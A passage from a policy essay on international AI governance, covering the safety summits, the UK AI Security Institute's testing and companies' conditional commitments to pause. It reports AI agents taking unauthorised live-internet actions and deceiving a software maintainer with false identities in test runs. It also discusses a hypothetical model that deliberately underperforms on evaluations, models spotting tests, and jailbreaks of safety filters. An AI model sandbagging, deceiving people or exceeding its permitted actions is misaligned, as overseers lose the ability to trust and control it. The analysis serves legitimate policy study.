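France had an economic motive for the new agenda. President Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to catch up with American and Chinese developers, and as the summit opened he announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, which it presented as the first in the Global South. The Indian organisers wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI and have a say in its development.

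In New Delhi the United States, the UK and China endorsed the declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives, mostly to spread access to the technology, but did not address the loss of control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the summit, so American support for the declaration was not a sign of a new willingness to accept limits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

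The hosts had serious reasons for changing the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, and access to AI affects them more directly than a decision to halt a training run in California. But a meeting that suits a hundred countries is a poor place to negotiate a halt, which would mainly need the consent of the United States, China and a few companies. As more countries joined, the summits moved away from this subject, on which only a few of them could act.

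### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can manage them, but does not recommend policies. The countries at Bletchley Park backed the idea for the report, and at Seoul the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel.

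The 2026 edition described loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

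That last finding describes Corvane's problem almost exactly. It is useful to a government because it comes from a panel that many other governments helped choose, so an official who wants to act no longer has to begin by proving that the problem exists.

But the report reviews evidence that others have made available. Bengio's team has no right to enter a company, so the report can alert governments to the kind of model that Corvane has without revealing that Corvane has one. The field was also moving too quickly for an annual report, so in October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. Five months after the 2026 edition, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The incident made the risk of losing control of AI much less hypothetical, although it didn't meet the report's definition of loss of control because OpenAI was able to contain the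 agents.

### The return of the subject in late 2026

The question of control came back at the UN General Assembly in September, after AI agents had done something obviously dangerous. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

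The Future of Life Institute wants much stronger measures. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls but asked every country to license developers, make them liable for harm, ban the most dangerous work (including recursive self-improvement), and keep companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements out of its market. Each of these measures would give a government some authority that a declaration does not.

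The United States had meanwhile been organising support for the opposite approach in the G20, the group of major economies that it chaired in 2026. A White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Every member, including China, Russia and the UK, then endorsed the American text at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina. These "Carolina Principles", which are also non-binding, ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new AI regulators, work with industry to vet new technology and consider the costs of delaying products (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

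G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Miami. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December 2026, so there was no result as of early December.

The UK takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the General Assembly that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November, he named the plan the Manchester Compact at a hearing of the House of Commons Liaison Committee. He told MPs that AI might soon develop itself with little or no human involvement, citing a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute.

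10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles, which it calls guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

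If G20 members put the second and third principles into law, people outside a company would have a much better chance of learning about a model like Corvane's. Independent experts could also help with verification if they could check whether a company had stopped, not just how it managed its risks. The first principle is the most relevant to takeover risk, but it leaves out who would step in and whether they could do so against the developer's wishes. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, and they can decline.

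IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, almost a year after the hearing. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wanted international work to begin at once, and his office promised the institute would publish details of proposed standards before the Miami summit.

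His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he recalled in his UN speech that the G20 had set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into effect. The precedent is encouraging, but those governments were reacting to a crash that had already happened, and most of them had regulators with legal powers over banks. Few have a comparable regulator for frontier AI, and under the Carolina Principles they would avoid creating one.

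American resistance is the most obvious obstacle. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, adds China's ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. One way around American resistance and China's ambitions would be to go ahead with whichever countries are willing. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes Britain's aim as a regulatory coalition of this kind, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges the UK to advance cooperation among middle powers.

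A coalition without the United States and China would fail the test of reach, because most frontier developers would be outside it. It might still have some influence over those developers if its members made up a large enough market and were prepared to close that market to them, as Aguirre suggests, but the British proposal does not include that threat.

### Shared knowledge or a substitute for action

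The case for the summits is that governments cannot agree to limit a danger they do not understand. There is decent evidence that the meetings improved their understanding. The vague reference to "issues of control" at Bletchley became a specific list of behaviours at Seoul less than seven months later. The International AI Safety Report gave governments a common account of the evidence. Burnham's 2026 warning to Parliament relied on an institute that the UK had announced around the time of the first summit. Without these, the reaction to the Hugging Face attack would probably have been slower and less well informed.

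The objection to the AI summits, that declarations let governments appear to act without legislating, is hard to show for most countries. The European Union and South Korea both signed the summit texts and passed AI laws in the same period, so the summits evidently did not stop governments that wanted to legislate. The Trump administration opposed new AI regulators anyway, so it did not need a summit as an excuse.

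The charge that summits delay action is fairer in the UK's case. In 2024 a new Labour government announced that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. By December 2026, despite pressure from Parliament, it was putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A national law would bind only developers within British jurisdiction, so there is a case for seeking wider agreement. But the UK could require those developers to report incidents and admit independent experts without waiting for other countries, and neither step would force them to stop work while their rivals carried on. If the law has to wait for a compact that may not come until November 2027, and that the United States may not accept, the summit is delaying action.

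## Government AI safety institutes

The letter that Burnham quoted to MPs came from one of the few government bodies that test frontier models themselves. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in autumn 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea grew out of a meeting earlier that year where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating.

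Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported a speech in which Sunak pointed out that only AI developers were then testing whether their technology was safe. He also said the UK would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would test first, and its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that what it learned would inform regulation. The UK still has no dedicated AI law, so the institute tests models without any legal power over the companies that make them.

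In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists did not deal with free speech or bias. The institute's subjects still included the ways AI could undermine human control, which Kyle listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

### How AISI tests a model

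AISI needs a developer's agreement to test its models. At the Bletchley Park summit, several companies agreed to government evaluations, according to the trade association techUK (2024). AISI prioritizes systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025.

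AISI can get versions of models that are not available to customers. For AISI's work on GPT-5, OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This lets testers measure what a model can do, whereas a tester with an ordinary account might only measure how well the filters work.

The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, and how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards. Several other studies listed by AISI (2026) are more relevant to takeover. They examine whether a model can copy itself to other machines, whether it would sabotage AI safety research, and how to detect a model that underperforms on purpose. AISI also reads transcripts of AI agents' actions during tests, so if Corvane had invited it, it would have had a better chance of catching Corvane's model than the evaluator who saw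 only the scores.

AISI passes its findings to the developer, national security officials and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public sees much less. AISI publishes some studies and a regular summary of trends, but techUK reported in 2024 that AISI would keep detailed results private to prevent manipulation, presumably because developers could otherwise prepare their models for the tests. Ministers do not routinely say which models AISI is testing. Liam Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his parliamentary committee had waited almost two months for AISI to respond to a request for a meeting.

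### What happens after a bad result

AISI can recommend fixes, but developers decide whether to adopt them, and they often do. AISI and its American counterpart attacked the filters that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. Anthropic changed the design of the filters. The American testers also found two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

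These findings made products safer, and developers fixed some of the problems before release. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* says AISI found weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before launch. But the entry is a weak source and does not name the model.

All of these cases concern people misusing a model, and the developer could fix the safeguards without giving up the product. A model that deceives its testers may have no quick fix, and withholding it might be the only safe response. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of an institute's finding. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. On 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more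 often than earlier OpenAI models.

A government can also respond by helping others prepare. In April 2026, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. AISI had found that month that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attack simulations. Such a warning can reduce the harm hackers do, but it doesn't slow the development of the models.

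### The July 2026 runs

AISI uncovered more serious behaviour in July 2026, during what was meant to be a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. Seven models made 122 runs in total, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

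In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

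The numbers imply that Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate is a good guide to what would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs were not independent because some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

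The set-up also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, and it could not be sure when they understood that their actions were real. But the mistake only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

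This was far from an attempted takeover, since the agents were pursuing the goal AISI had set them and did not try to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. But they deceived people without being told to, which is worrying. AISI had never before seen these risks "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

The incident offers only limited reassurance about AISI's ability to detect misconduct by AI agents. AISI was measuring the agents' hacking skill and had no system watching them for misconduct as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Access to models before release had not prevented the surprise either. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*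 (2026), a minister had told the House of Lords in June that AISI had used early access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, to identify risks in advance.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of seeing the problem. It could do so because the runs were its own, but it had no power to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 from anyone else. It continued to investigate with the help of both companies.

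### The American body

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order by President Joe Biden. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

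The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the center's new purposes were to strengthen American competitiveness, assess foreign AI and guard against what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute had never had the power to impose limits.

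The work changed less than the stated mission. CAISI still made voluntary agreements with developers and tested for capabilities that might threaten national security, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry. But its published mission is less explicit about loss of control than AISI's. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST later also dropped "Safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 organisations.

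In the autumn of 2026, the body took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This came after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The term here covers all AI, so the new name does not mean that CAISSI specialises in systems far beyond human ability.

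The US institute, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press (2026). That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. The United States therefore spends much less than Britain on testing models, even though most of the leading developers are American.

But CAISI is closer to people with power over those developers. It has a part in the White House plan to vet frontier models before release, and in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An adverse finding by CAISI's small team could therefore matter more than the same finding by a large British team, if the White House chose to act on it.

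### Who decides whether AISI sees a model

Anthropic exposed the weakness of voluntary access on 1 September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without submitting it to AISI, although it had given American testers access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

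Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report cited in Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

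Britain regained access after talks with Washington. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, still under voluntary agreements. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

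AISI therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, Washington's as well. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI published its findings on Mythos 5. No public evidence connects the two events, and the American policy is another possible explanation. Still, any tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

The UK could legally require testing before release. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A legal duty would make it harder for companies to refuse testing, but it might not secure the same quality of access as the voluntary system. A company doing the minimum could hand over the finished product and withhold the unfiltered versions that make AISI's tests informative.

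A duty that applied only before release would also miss models that a company keeps for its own use. Corvane could train its successor, use it to develop the next model and never sell it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

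AISI does some work on internal use. It has tried to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier developers use to watch AI agents inside their own companies, for example. But it does this by agreement, and no British law requires a developer to show AISI a model it has no plans to release. (Embedded evaluators, who would work inside developers, are one proposed answer.)

### The international network and China

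In 2024 governments with similar bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name no longer includes "safety" either. The UK has coordinated it since December 2025. Its ten members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister described the network's purpose as advancing the science of evaluation.

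Much of the network's work is technical. In 2025 members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to discuss best practice. The network cannot inspect a developer or order a halt. It could still help verify an agreement to limit a dangerous capability one day, because the governments involved would first need to measure that capability in the same way.

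China is not a member. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) names the Chinese AI Safety Network as a counterpart inspired by the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research organisations launched in 2025, is another possible counterpart. There is little public evidence that either has the kind of access to unreleased models that AISI has.

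British and American testers can examine some Chinese models without anyone's permission, because many of the best are open-weight. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. But they can test such a model only after its weights are public, by which time nobody can recall it.

AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If an American developer withheld a model because AISI found its hacking skills too dangerous, an open-weight model with similar skills might appear within a year. Withholding the model would give defenders some time to prepare, but the developer would bear a commercial cost for a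 fairly short delay in the spread of those skills.

### The letter of November 2026

AISI's letter to Burnham went beyond individual models. In the passage he read to MPs on 30 November, the institute wrote that it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but it gave no probability. It added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies were using AI more to build their next models.

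AISI was firmer in the letter about present safety methods. According to The Straits Times, it wrote that these had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI is well placed to judge this, since it has spent three years attacking developers' safeguards. Without such evidence, a government has no good grounds for assuming that the methods will work, though they may still do so.

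Burnham used stronger language than AISI, telling the committee that the world was at a "tipping point", which conveys little of the institute's uncertainty. Still, the letter brought a technical warning to a prime minister before a disaster, as a government testing body should. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman. He could ask them to slow down, but AISI had no power to make them.

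## Companies' promises to stop, and competition between them

Several developers have voluntarily promised to stop under certain conditions. Each company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training produce a biological weapon, or doing AI research without people. It also describes the safeguards such a model would need. If a model gains the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company promises not to release it and, in stricter versions, not to continue training it.

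A company promises early so that it can set its conditions for stopping before it has a finished product and impatient customers. Whether it sticks to them may depend on what its rivals are doing at the time.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made this promise together at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China.

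In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below those thresholds.

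The word "develop" is important because it covers training as well as release. The text also contains no exception for a company whose rivals continue. If Corvane had signed and had listed deliberate failure on a hacking test as intolerable, it would have had to stop training the successor regardless of what its rival was doing.

But Corvane would have written that list itself, taking advice from its government only "as appropriate", and would also have judged whether its model had crossed the threshold. The signatories could change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly. They agreed to share with their home governments details too sensitive to publish, which might have helped an official find out about Corvane's model, but again only "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them,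 according to the UK government.

The easiest part of the promise to check is whether each company published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies ten months after the deadline. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories. Comparing METR's list with the original 16 shows that ten had published and six had not: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

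Zhipu is the most important absence. It was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and AISI found one of its GLM models to be only months behind closed frontier models at hacking. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two other Chinese developers of strong open-weight models, were not original signatories.

METR counted the frameworks companies had published, but that count doesn't measure whether companies follow them. The Seoul text doesn't assign an outside body to check this. Each company is supposed to demonstrate its own compliance, so it could meet the deadline with a framework that never requires it to stop anything.

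### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, before the Seoul summit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

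Anthropic kept the pledge through three revisions but loosened some of the rules around it. In the original policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024 it triggered only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the levels of ability it first had in mind did not require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic also extended the time that improvements to a model could accumulate before a full evaluation from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly. Both explanations are reasonable, but both changes also made the policy easier to follow.

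Anthropic dropped the pledge itself in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for a "highly capable" model. A model meets that standard if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, to about double the earlier rate, probably because of automated research. Anthropic's obligations then depend on what it knows about its competitors.

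| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No commitment to delay |

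The policy does not state the last row, which follows from the other two. The promise to delay in the first row holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It therefore ends when a careless rival catches up, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

In April 2026, after readers commented on the new version, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in cases the table does not cover. The current wording is that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

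If Anthropic had a model like Corvane's, which hides its abilities from testers but cannot replace the company's researchers, it would not have to stop training. For models that might deceive or sabotage, Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports on their capabilities, their tendencies and how it monitors them. Under that plan, it would have to publish a report but could keep training while writing it.

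Those reports improve detection. At least 200 employees see each one unredacted, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and outside experts who review a report can publish their criticisms. Corvane's engineer would have had a way to report her finding. In effect, Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with several promises to disclose information.

### The case for dropping it

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that the risk to society depends on all frontier developers, so if the careful ones paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

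*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, gives a more personal defence. The policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

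The concession matters because a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anyone who relied on the 2023 pledge, such as an employee deciding where to work or a legislator deciding whether to regulate, was relying on a document that Anthropic could rewrite.

A lone pause may not make the world less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, a leader that insists on complete safety loses, but the chance of disaster falls. Anthropic's argument looks stronger when several developers are close together, because the others would keep racing one another after the careful one dropped out.

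But every developer can make the same argument, and most probably count themselves among the careful ones. If they all accept it, none of them stops. Grace's question about what would prevent the companies from agreeing on a mutual pause is therefore a better challenge to Anthropic than the complaint that it should have been willing to stop alone. Anthropic has at least named an obstacle, which is that it may not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

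### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a careless rival

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are.

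One route to the Critical level is recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would recognise this by a superhuman AI researcher, or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), "sustainably for several months". If nobody recognised the AI researcher as superhuman, several generations could arrive before the faster pace had lasted long enough to count, so the halt might come rather late.

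The framework also has a clause for competition. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and three conditions apply:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
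- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's. But the least careful company can still set the level that OpenAI has to exceed, which is very low if that company has almost no safeguards.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is part of the ordinary assessment, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce it publicly. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

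The April 2025 review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to AI misalignment inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's, though, when the company cannot find out how careful a rival is. In that case OpenAI has no grounds for lowering its safeguards, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. The difference is considerable because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models and internal precautions.

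Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarizes it in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. According to that summary, the company must approve a documented safety case before it deploys a model broadly, and it acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is a milder form of Anthropic's collective action problem. The acknowledgement gives other companies a reason to adopt the measures, but it does not by itself permit Google DeepMind to lower its safeguards if they don't.

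### How close the competition is

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. In 2026 it reported that the lead in the index had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

This suggests that the first row of Anthropic's table would almost never apply. A company that typically loses the lead within two months, even without pausing, will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The index is only a rough guide to how close competitors are, because it covers general ability rather than automated research and leaves out anything companies have not released. A model can also lose first place by a margin that no customer would notice. Still, the industry would have to change a lot before any company had the kind of lead that Anthropic's promise depends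 on.

Close competition also gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, there had been recent reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This evidence is second-hand and concerns one company, and hurry is not the only possible explanation. OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every covered model and adds slower work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, if its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Better automation would shorten reviews even without competition.

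But Corvane's model failed this kind of quick test on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model deliberately underperforms, testers must either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. They have to notice the underperformance first, though. Corvane noticed only because an engineer read the model's working notes, and reading such notes takes time.

### Whether the promises changed any decision

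Before the summer of 2026, the promises seem to have affected which safeguards companies built more than whether they built or released a model. The clearest case is Anthropic's third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include the filters that AISI attacked on that model, controls on who can bypass those filters, and stronger security against theft of the model.

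Anthropic regards this kind of "forcing function" as a past success of its policy. This self-assessment is plausible, because a written rule that a company cannot release a model without a certain filter gives the people building it a deadline and a claim on the budget.

The same episode shows how a company can adjust a rule to fit its situation. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal the model hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if protecting against insiders had been easy.

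No company is publicly known to have halted training before summer 2026 because its framework required it. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, and the company never invoked it. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote in its policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". So there is no evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept the original pledge under pressure.

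OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this suspicion and the Hugging Face attack as the company's two reasons for slowing its work, and promised a revised framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, but linked to the 2025 version of the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

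The threshold therefore influenced a decision, which sceptics of voluntary promises might not have expected. But OpenAI was working out the detailed requirements after it had finished the model they would apply to, and the main reason to make such a promise in advance is to avoid doing that.

### What a conditional promise is worth

A promise that lapses when rivals are careless is at least more honest than an unconditional one that the company would break. Anthropic's 2023 pledge gave outsiders a reason to think one company would stop whatever the others did. If that was never likely, outsiders are better off knowing, because they can look for something else to rely on.

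Conditional promises can also be enough to produce a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' game, when a catastrophe is about twice as bad as a safe win is good, each side does best to pause if the other does. Two developers in that position need only promise to stop if the other does, but each has to believe that the other is keeping its word.

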